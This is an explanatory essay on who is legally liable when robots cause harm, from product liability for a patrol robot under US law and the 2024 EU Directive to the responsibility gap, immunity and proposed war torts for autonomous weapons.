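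Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary person would expect. A jury could easily decide that people expect a patrol robot to stop for a pedestrian. But most people don't know what these robots can do, and their expectations may come from advertising.

The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits, and usually requires the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. The woman might need an engineer to testify that a second scanner, at modest cost, would have detected her. California accepts either test. Under its risk-utility test, once she shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

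A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. If the manual recommends at most five robots per operator, a guard company that runs twenty will look careless. If the manual gives no guidance on staffing, the woman can argue that the omission made the robot defective. The maker can't rely on a warning alone where it could reasonably have removed the danger, especially since a pedestrian never sees the manual.

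These tests mostly apply to the product as the maker sold it, so a bad software update is hard to classify. The woman could argue that the update was itself a defective product or that the maker was negligent in releasing it. Some states also require makers to warn about dangers they discover after a sale.

Tristan Ingold, who works on AI governance, argues in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (2026) that product liability assumes predictable products and clear human oversight, and that robots break both assumptions. He is partly right, because a maker may say that it could not have foreseen what a learning system would do. But neither test requires a maker to have predicted the exact mistake, and a pedestrian in front of a patrol robot is a highly foreseeable hazard.

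### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law. As before, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

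Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, so a company that supplies the robot's AI can be liable as a manufacturer. If both the AI supplier and the robot's maker are liable, the woman can recover the full amount from either. If the maker is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer.

A guard company that only uses a robot is not liable under the Directive. It can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the robot, for example by adding the tall camera mast described earlier, or if it presents itself as the maker by putting its own name on the robot. A company that covers a robot with its logo may therefore take on a manufacturer's liability without intending to.

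A maker can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The most important change for robots is that this defence no longer applies if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a connected digital service within the maker's control. The maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so the change probably covers nearly every modern patrol robot. Claims normally expire ten years after a robot first goes on the market.

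A maker can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence could become common in cases about trained software, whose mistakes are hard to find by testing. But the Directive's introduction says that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm it causes, and courts will have to reconcile the two. EU states may also remove the defence for some products, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national legislation by the law firm Reed Smith.

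The Directive also helps with evidence. If the woman's claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and sensor logs, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the robot was defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence
- the robot breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, including any rule that it must keep a log
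- an obvious malfunction caused the injury

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions. American claimants already have broad access to a defendant's documents once they sue, but claimants in many EU countries have had much less.

### When and where the new rules apply

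The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith notes that the EU corrected this date from 9 December. Robots already in service by then stay under the 1985 rules, possibly for years. A substantial modification, even just a software update, can bring an old robot under the new rules.

Each EU state has to write the Directive into national law, and several are late. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. The Bundestag passed Germany's act in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new German rules apply from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria had not sent a government bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

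If a member state is late in implementing the Directive, the woman generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. The state's courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and she might have a claim against the state for the delay. The UK has left the EU and still uses a 1987 Act based on the old directive.

Unlike the Machinery Regulation, the Directive has no exclusion for police or military products, so a company that sells a purpose-built riot robot can be liable if a defect injures a bystander. But the bystander would find it harder to use the presumption that a product is defective if it breaks safety rules, because the machinery rules do not apply to that robot. A court might also restrict access to secret military data. The Directive covers only defects, so it would not help someone injured because an officer misused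 a robot that worked properly. That person's claim would be against the state, which may have immunity.

### Five explanations for the same collision

The woman can sue both companies and let the evidence show which of them is responsible. The result depends heavily on what went wrong.

| Cause | Operator, and so the employer | Guard company's own negligence | Maker or supplier in the US | Maker or supplier under the new EU rules |
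|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Unlikely | If it skipped maintenance | Likely if the fault existed at sale | Likely if the fault existed at sale |
| Poor update | Unlikely | If it ignored signs of trouble | Possible, but unsettled | Likely |
| Ignored alert | Only if a reasonable operator would have responded | Likely if understaffed | Possible | Possible |
| Wrong map | If an employee made it carelessly | If it failed to check the map | Depends on who supplied it | Likely if part of the maker's service |
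| Hacked link | Only if the operator was careless with security | If it left security weak | Possible if foreseeable | Likely if the robot was insecure |

**Sensor fault.** If the scanner was faulty from the start, the maker is the obvious defendant. If it wore out after three years, the maker can argue that the defect arose after sale. The new EU rules still allow that defence because their exception for software does not cover worn parts. The injured woman could reply that a well-designed robot would detect that the scanner had failed and stop.

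A sensor can also work as designed and still miss an obstacle. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that two delivery robots from different companies hit Chicago bus shelters within three days in March 2026. The first went through the glass, reportedly because the robot failed to detect it (AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot*). Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said that developers struggle to predict everything that can go wrong on a street. That is true of rare events, but glass bus shelters are common, so the difficulty of prediction would be a weak defence to a claim about the robot's design.

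Suppose the maker installs an update and the robot stops recognising people in dark clothing. Under the new EU rules, the maker can be liable even if the robot was safe when sold. If the maker had instead released a good safety update and the guard company had failed to install it, the maker would have a defence and the woman would have a strong negligence claim against the company.

**Ignored alert.** Suppose the robot sent an alert ten seconds before the collision. An operator who was busy with another robot probably wasn't negligent, so the woman would rely on the staffing claim. An operator who was watching a film probably was negligent, and the employer would have to pay. The maker could be liable too, because the Directive treats a machinery user's lapses of concentration as foreseeable. A robot that avoids pedestrians only if its operator answers quickly is therefore arguably defective.

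**Wrong map.** Suppose the map shows a footpath as a closed service lane, so the robot drives along it at full speed. If a guard company technician drew the map carelessly, the company is liable. The Directive probably treats a live map supplied by the maker as part of the robot, since it gives live traffic data for a navigation system as an example of a connected service. It is less clear whether the Directive covers a map file bought separately, because it does not count mere information as a product. American courts have treated some aviation charts as products, for example in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981). A robot should stop for a person in front of it, whatever its map shows, so the woman could also claim that its obstacle detection was defective.

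If an attacker hacks the robot's control link and steers it into the woman, the attacker is liable, but the police may never find them. In the United States, a deliberate crime by someone else can relieve a careless company of liability if the crime was unforeseeable. That defense would be hard to make if researchers had already published the security flaw. Under the EU Directive, a third party's attack does not reduce the maker's liability for an insecure robot. The guard company could also be negligent if it never changed the factory password.

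### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring negligence claims. It would not have made anyone liable without fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

The proposal would have helped the woman most against the guard company. Courts could have ordered companies that supplied or used high-risk AI to disclose evidence. If she had proved that the guard company failed to monitor the robot as instructed, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that this lapse contributed to the robot's failure to stop. The company could have rebutted the presumption.

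She must now rely on national law for both. The new product liability rules let her obtain evidence from the maker she is suing, but they do not settle whether a guard company that is not a party to the case must hand over its staffing records. In a country with weak disclosure rules, she may be able to prove that the robot was defective but not that the control room was understaffed.

The loss is limited, because the disclosure rules covered only high-risk AI, and many patrol robots might not have qualified. For other AI, the presumption would have applied only if a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. But the proposal also covered harms that the product liability rules leave out. If a robot's software wrongly identifies a man as a burglar and he loses his job, he has no physical injury to claim for under the new Directive, so he has to use data-protection, discrimination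 or ordinary negligence law.

### What has happened in real cases?

A lawsuit in Arizona closely resembles the example. Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant, was working at Arizona State University in September 2023 when a Starship delivery robot crossed in front of her. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports her claim that the robot suddenly reversed and knocked her down as she walked behind it. She alleges negligence and a defective product.

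Perez is suing Starship and an unnamed remote operator, alleging that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. She evidently doesn't know which, and the robot's records may be the only way to find out. Arizona requires delivery robot companies to have someone who monitors the robots and can take control, which gives her a specific duty to cite. Starship blames her own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

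In another case, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reported in July that a cyclist in New Jersey who says a robot hit him plans to sue Uber and a robot company.

The 2016 collision between a Knightscope K5 and a toddler does not appear to have led to a court judgment. The boy's injuries were reportedly minor, and that may be the main reason such cases rarely reach court. An engineer who can analyse a robot's logs may cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is too much to spend on a claim over a bruised foot. Liability law therefore puts little pressure on companies whose robots cause many small injuries, unless the victims can sue together or a regulator steps in.

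The best-known recent verdict on shared fault concerns a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, involving a Tesla on Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. The driver, George McGee, bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal (2026)).

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025 and assigned the rest to the driver, according to Claims Journal (2026). The verdict against Tesla was $243 million, of which about $43 million was its share of the compensation and $200 million was punitive damages. It was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death linked to Autopilot's operation, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by the defence law firm WSHB.

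Tesla's marketing was part of the case. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video, later revealed to be staged, in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A robot maker that advertises patrols without human supervision could face a similar argument if it later blames the operator for not watching the robot.

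An operator responsible for twenty robots is much less able to prevent an injury than McGee, who had the controls of a single car in front of him. A jury may well put more of the blame on the company that decided how many robots the operator would handle.

The amount the woman recovers also depends on whether each defendant owes only its own share of the damages. Suppose her injury costs $300,000, and a jury puts 67% of the fault on the guard company, which is bankrupt, and 33% on the maker. In Florida, where each defendant generally pays only its own share, she would recover $99,000. Under the EU Directive, a maker whose defective robot contributed to the injury can be liable for the full amount, even if the guard company was also careless.

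The trial judge refused to overturn the *Benavides* verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending as of the latest entry, from July, on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict, objecting to the punitive damages and to what it calls a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the court accepts the second argument, people in Florida may find it harder to claim that a robot should have had a safety feature that most competing robots lack.

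Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March. Its sponsor could reintroduce it.

### Should the law make compensation more certain?

Perlo and colleagues call for clearer liability rules for robots, and others have proposed strict liability and insurance as ways to pay victims without a long argument about fault. Strict liability removes the need to prove that the company was careless, while insurance ensures that a liable company can pay.

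**Compulsory insurance** already exists for many delivery robots, but usually not for patrol robots. EU law requires motor insurance for vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, or 14 km/h if they weigh more than 25 kg. A patrol robot that moves at walking pace falls below both limits, though national law may still require insurance. Insurers often start with a cautious price and adjust it as claims arrive, so they could insure patrol robots before knowing how often the robots injure people. The main objection to making this insurance compulsory is that insurers cannot set a fair price without that data, but they could help to collect it by requiring companies to report hours of use and accidents.

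Insurance alone would not help someone injured by a robot if nobody was liable. Britain has a better model for self-driving cars, which would also suit patrol robots well. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to work out whether the software or a sensor failed.

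**Strict liability for deployers** would make the guard company pay for injuries its robots cause, even if it had been careful. France already has a version of this, because whoever controls a thing is generally liable for the harm it does. Germany makes the keepers of motor vehicles strictly liable but generally exempts vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h, and most patrol robots would fall under that exemption. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the European Commission's 2022 proposal covered only fault-based liability.

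The economist Steven Shavell gave a strong argument for strict liability in 1980. Negligence law encourages companies to take care, but not to consider how much of a risky activity to do. Suppose each extra patrol is worth $5 to a guard company and causes an average of $8 in injuries that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under negligence law, a careful company runs the patrol because it doesn't have to pay for those injuries. Strict liability would make it pay the $8, so it would skip the patrol.

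The main objection to strict liability is that it would treat robots more harshly than people. A human guard who knocks someone down without being careless usually owes nothing, so strict liability could discourage companies from replacing guards with robots even when the robots are safer. But if robots injure very few people, the extra cost will be small. The guard company could also recover money from the maker when a defect caused the injury, and it can identify a defect more easily than a pedestrian can.

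As a compromise, Ingold proposes that companies that follow recognised safety frameworks be liable only for negligence, while others face strict liability. This would reward compliance, but without an agreed test for learned behaviour, a company could qualify for the lighter liability by passing tests of its robot's battery and brakes. Ingold accepts that compliance would first have to be defined for each type of robot.

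**Compensation funds** pay victims when nobody is liable or the liable company has no money. The new EU Directive allows states to set up such funds for defective products, preferably without public money. New Zealand pays for most accidental injuries regardless of fault and bars most lawsuits over them. Critics fear that a shared fund would make companies less careful, because safe and dangerous firms would both pay into it. A fund could reduce this problem by charging companies with worse records more and by suing negligent companies after paying their victims. Administering a separate fund for a small number of patrol robots may cost more than it is worth, so extending an existing fund for victims of uninsured drivers would make more sense.

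**Legal personality** would let the woman sue the robot itself. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, partly because the status could shield manufacturers from responsibility. A robot also has no money of its own. Supporters reply that a company is a legal person too, and that the law could require each robot to hold insurance or a fund. But the insurance would then pay the woman, and a legislature can require insurance without making the robot a person. By 2020, the Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

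## Who is responsible when a state's robot does harm that no person chose?

Often no court can convict anyone, and the victim's family may not be able to sue the state. Some cases fail because nobody had a guilty or careless state of mind, which is partly due to the robot's autonomy. Others fail because the law shields the state, its officers or its suppliers from lawsuits even when somebody was careless, as it did long before robots existed.

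Suppose an American captain fighting abroad deploys a robot to guard a road near a village for two hours. The robot chooses its own targets. Its software mistakes a farmer carrying a hoe for a soldier with a rifle, and the robot kills him. The robot had passed its tests and its legal review, and the captain had followed the manual.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

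1. People are responsible for harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. A learning machine can act in ways that neither its maker nor its user can control or foresee.
3. The machine itself cannot bear the blame.
4. So when such a machine does harm in this way, nobody is responsible.

Matthias illustrates the first premise with a candle. If it burns down a house during normal use, the owner is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If it explodes, the maker is responsible, because the owner had no reason to expect that.

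A learning machine fits neither case. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to drive there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on what it had learned on Mars.

Sparrow considers who is to blame if an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they cannot control what it learns later. The officer who deployed it did not control its decisions. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that people would sympathize with. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot bear full responsibility for them.

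Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, including those of enemy soldiers. It would therefore be wrong to use a weapon if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

But this argument does not clearly cover the farmer. Sparrow's main example is an aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons of its own. Sparrow accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon may be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer remains responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. A robot that mistakes a hoe for a rifle is more like a stray shell than that aircraft.

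### Does the captain control the robot?

An obvious objection to the second premise is that engineers can measure how often a robot errs, especially if the army stops it from learning after the tests. Matthias anticipated this and argued that a low error rate does not rule out a particular mistake, so it does not settle who is responsible for one.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders can be responsible for taking a risk even if they do not control how it turns out. In Himmelreich's account, a commander controls an outcome when, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if they gave a certain order and not otherwise. The captain had no such control over the farmer's death, since the robot might have held its fire in slightly different light. But the captain did control whether the robot might shoot someone, because without the order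 it would have shot nobody. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives, and who is plainly responsible despite being unable to choose the victim.

The captain also has some control over the risk. The robot in the earlier road example would fire at an average of 3.8 civilian vehicles a day. If traffic were even around the clock, limiting the robot to two hours would cut that to about 0.3.

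Himmelreich's argument shows that the captain must answer for the decision, but not that the captain is to blame. A mountain rescue leader who sends rangers on a dangerous mission has to explain the decision if one of them dies, but may have done nothing wrong. Similarly, the captain must explain why the robot was on that road, but if the decision was reasonable, nobody deserves punishment.

Himmelreich counts a case as a responsibility gap only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. If a robot shoots a farmer at dusk because it mistakes his hoe for a weapon, there may be no gap, since a soldier who made the same mistake might not deserve punishment either. The troubling errors are therefore the ones a careful soldier would not have made, such as shooting the farmer in broad daylight because of an odd shadow on the hoe.

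Being able to leave the weapon switched off is not enough to give the captain control over what it does. A driver also chooses to start a car, but is not to blame if the brakes fail without warning. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the option alone is enough. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, published a better version of the argument, which holds politicians and commanders morally responsible if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon's unpredictability could lead to many deaths. This shifts attention from the captain to the people who chose the weapon and accepted its error rate. They usually have less of an excuse, because they had months to think about it and saw the test results.

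### Can someone else take the blame?

Some philosophers reject the third premise. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that some systems can be blameworthy in a limited sense, because their conduct can reflect on them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* responds to the objection that there would be nobody to punish. Even if these philosophers are right about very advanced machines, a classification error reveals no ill will, and scrapping the robot would mostly punish the taxpayers who paid for it.

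In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. A general who had accepted responsibility for the robot would have a strong reason to insist on better tests, and a victim's family would know whom to confront. But volunteering does not make anyone guilty of a crime, so the idea works better for consequences such as resignation or a public apology. It also needs a senior volunteer, because a captain ordered to accept responsibility would become another "moral crumple zone".

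Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new technologies, and *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* emphasises demanding answers from others. Tigard is right that people can still demand explanations after a robot kills someone, but a demand is not much use if nobody has a duty to respond or knows why the robot fired. Flexibility could also let an institution blame whoever is most convenient.

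Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four parts. In the farmer's case, they would be:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the death.
- **Moral accountability:** the captain can't explain to the family why the robot fired.
- **Public accountability:** the defence ministry can't explain it to citizens, perhaps because only a private supplier understands the software.
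- **Active responsibility:** the engineers and officers did not see preventing such deaths as their own job.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" who focus too narrowly on culpability. They add that large bureaucracies caused similar responsibility gaps before machines could learn, because so many people contribute to each decision. Separating culpability from other kinds of responsibility is more useful than debating whether a responsibility gap exists, because an army can keep better logs and give named officers clear duties even if nobody deserves blame for a particular death.

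Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome because machines can relieve people of the burden of terrible choices. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, sees this relief as the most pressing danger, fearing that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their responsibility. Filler's concern is more convincing for armed robots, because a commander who feels no burden has less reason to ask whether to deploy the robot at all.

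### Suing American police

Suppose instead that an American city's police robot makes a similar mistake and shoots a man carrying an umbrella. Federal law lets him sue state and local officials, but he would have to show that they violated his constitutional rights. Under the roadblock ruling described earlier, a "seizure" requires police to stop someone by the means they intended. The software, not an officer, selected the man, and no court appears to have decided whether such a shooting counts as a seizure. If the shooting was an accident, showing that police were careless would not establish a constitutional violation.

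The officer who deployed the robot could also claim **qualified immunity**, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. Very little earlier law covers armed robots. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), judges have been able to dismiss a claim on this ground without deciding whether the conduct was unconstitutional, so the next victim may face the same lack of precedent. Courts can still deny immunity if the violation was obvious.

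Cities do not have qualified immunity, but they are not automatically liable for what their officers do. Under *Monell* (1978), the man must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. If he blames poor training, he must show "deliberate indifference", which is much harder to prove than negligence. Claimants may find it easier to show a policy when a robot did the harm, because a firing threshold that a police department installs on every robot looks a lot like a city policy, which one officer's bad judgment rarely is.

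He could also sue under state law, and the rules on government immunity vary by state. Texas allows some claims over motor-driven equipment, but only if an employee would be personally liable, so a mistake that was nobody's fault would not qualify. A separate rule covers injuries from the condition or use of government property. Texas caps damages against a city at $250,000 per person and keeps its immunity for some police decisions.

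### Suing the American armed forces and their suppliers

The farmer's family would have even less chance of successfully suing the US military. The federal government has sovereign immunity, so people can sue it only where Congress has agreed. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 permits many negligence claims but excludes those "arising out of the combatant activities" of the armed forces in wartime. It also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, and both exclusions apply regardless of how careful the captain was.

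In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, equipped with the highly automated Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed claims by victims' families against both the government and the companies that made the ship's weapons system.

Suppliers have a separate defence, which the Supreme Court created in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and the co-pilot drowned. His family blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if:

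- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met them
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not

This test is easier to apply to a hatch than to a trained model. If the Army specified only that the robot must recognise soldiers with 95% accuracy, the maker chose the training data, and the Army arguably never approved the feature that killed the farmer. If the Army reviewed the data and set the firing threshold itself, the maker's defence would be much stronger. Suppliers could therefore have an incentive to involve the Army closely in the design. That may improve safety, but it leaves the family with nobody to sue.

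In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), the Supreme Court narrowed military contractors' protection from lawsuits. A Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him properly and had let him check out tools he used to build the bomb. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries, sued Fluor for negligence. An appeals court held that federal law blocked the claim because it arose from combatant activities. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the military had not ordered or authorised the conduct Hencely complained of.

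A contractor that supervises robots on a base could therefore face a lawsuit if its staff ignore the Army's instructions. The decision helps the farmer's family less, because the robot was doing what the Army had deployed it to do. But it casts doubt on the part of *Koohi* that protected the manufacturers, since the Supreme Court rejected blanket protection for contractors in combat. According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), contractors are likely to reconsider their prices, so the government may pay for some of this liability anyway.

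The military can make voluntary payments to the families of civilians it kills. In 2019, Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for this, but families have no right to the money.

### Human-rights claims in Europe

A European family in a similar position could bring a claim against the state under the European Convention on Human Rights without identifying a guilty officer. The state must effectively investigate a killing by its forces, and it can be at fault for bad planning alone, as in the Gibraltar case. Such a claim isn't subject to qualified immunity or the American rule on city policies. In England and Wales, ordinary negligence claims are easier too, because a chief constable is liable for wrongs that officers commit on duty.

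However, the court may find no violation of the Convention if the planners took proper care and could not have foreseen the error. The state would still have to explain what happened, which could narrow the gap in public accountability.

Claims from foreign battlefields are much less certain to succeed, because European armies also have some immunity there. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the Convention generally did not cover deaths during active fighting between armies, although it took a broader view in a 2025 case about Russia's actions in Ukraine. National courts can be just as restrictive. After a German colonel ordered a 2009 air strike that killed many civilians near Kunduz, Afghanistan, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that German state-liability law did not cover the country's combat operations abroad.

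### War crimes and command responsibility

Criminal law requires a guilty mind. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can convict someone of attacking civilians only if they did so intentionally. Under the ICC's general rule, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The captain meant to stop enemy soldiers and knew only that a mistake was possible, so a conviction is very unlikely. (The United States has not joined the ICC, but a British captain would face this test.)

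The answer could change if the captain learned that the robot was shooting farmers every day and left it on. Some courts would also accept less than intent. In *Galić* (2003), a case about the siege of Sarajevo, a UN tribunal held that recklessness was enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. A captain who never read the test results might be guilty under that standard, but one who read them and took sensible precautions would not be.

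Under **command responsibility**, courts can convict commanders who did not order a crime if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure this responsibility by dividing decisions among developers, operators and the machine.

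Command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a robot can't commit one because it has no intent. A commander can't punish a robot either. The doctrine still applies if a sergeant deliberately sets the robot to shoot villagers and the captain knowingly lets it happen, because the sergeant has committed a crime.

IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that criminal law has long dealt with people who act through others, and recommends the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of the doctrines. These doctrines fit deliberate misuse well, since someone who kills with a robot is as guilty as someone who kills with a trained dog, but they don't make an honest mistake murder. A legislature could make it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon negligently, but a captain who took care would not be guilty of that crime either.

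### The state's own responsibility

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when software chose the target. If a killing broke the law of armed conflict, the state must make reparation, which can include compensation, even if no soldier is found guilty.

The killing may not have broken the law, though. The law of armed conflict generally tolerates honest, reasonable mistakes by soldiers who took feasible precautions. It is unclear how this rule applies to software, which has no honest beliefs, but a tribunal would probably ask whether the people who tested and deployed the robot took enough care.

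The family also has no general right to claim under these rules. Their government would have to claim on their behalf, and it may be weak, friendly with the United States or uninterested. Courts in the farmer's country would probably help little, because in 2012 the International Court of Justice confirmed that states are immune in foreign courts for what their armed forces do in war. Iran did pursue the *Vincennes* case at the International Court, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

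One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to suppose the captain had been reckless. That would strengthen a claim that lacked only a guilty mind, but it would not affect a claim blocked by immunity.

| Route | Careful captain | Reckless captain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| War-crime charge (captain from an ICC state) | Fails | Possible in some courts | No guilty mind |
| Command responsibility for the robot's act | Fails | Still fails | No human subordinate committed a crime |
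| Lawsuit against the US military | Fails | Still fails | Immunity |
| Lawsuit against the maker | Uncertain | Uncertain | Contractor defence |
| Lawsuit against an officer, if it were a US police robot | Probably fails | Could still fail | No intent, then qualified immunity |
| Human-rights claim, if it were a European army | Uncertain | Stronger | Whether the Convention covers the battlefield |
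| Claim by the farmer's government | Uncertain | Stronger | Must show a breach |

### War torts

In 2016, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a way around both obstacles. Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could seriously violate the law of armed conflict without anyone having committed a war crime, and that states should be strictly liable for these "war torts" (a tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation). In 2022, Crootof broadened the proposal to cover civilian harm from lawful attacks too, whatever weapon caused it. The farmer's family would have to show only that the American robot killed him.

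This would compensate victims and make armies pay for their robots' mistakes, as strict liability would do for guard companies. Armies would then have a reason to raise the firing threshold or send a soldier to check.

The main objection is that states would have to agree to it. Governments that would not accept a treaty on autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept open-ended bills for using them. A state might agree to a fixed scale of payments because its costs would be easier to predict, but low payments would weaken the incentive to take care.

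Others worry that a rich army could treat payments for dead civilians as a running cost and keep killing. Payment also does not express the condemnation that Sparrow thinks victims are owed. Crootof replies that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, much as a drunk driver can be both prosecuted and sued. This is a good answer when someone is guilty, but in the farmer's case there may be nobody to condemn, so the choice is between compensation and nothing.

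A rule that covered only autonomous weapons could also lead to more civilian deaths. If a robot would wrongly kill two civilians in an operation and ordinary artillery would kill five, an army that has to pay only for the robot's victims has a reason to use the artillery. The broader proposal from 2022 avoids this problem, but it would cost states far more, so they are even less likely to accept it.

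Proof would be difficult too. The family may know that something shot the farmer from across a field, but not whether it was an American robot, an enemy drone or a soldier. The robot's log could settle the question, but the army that would have to pay holds the log.
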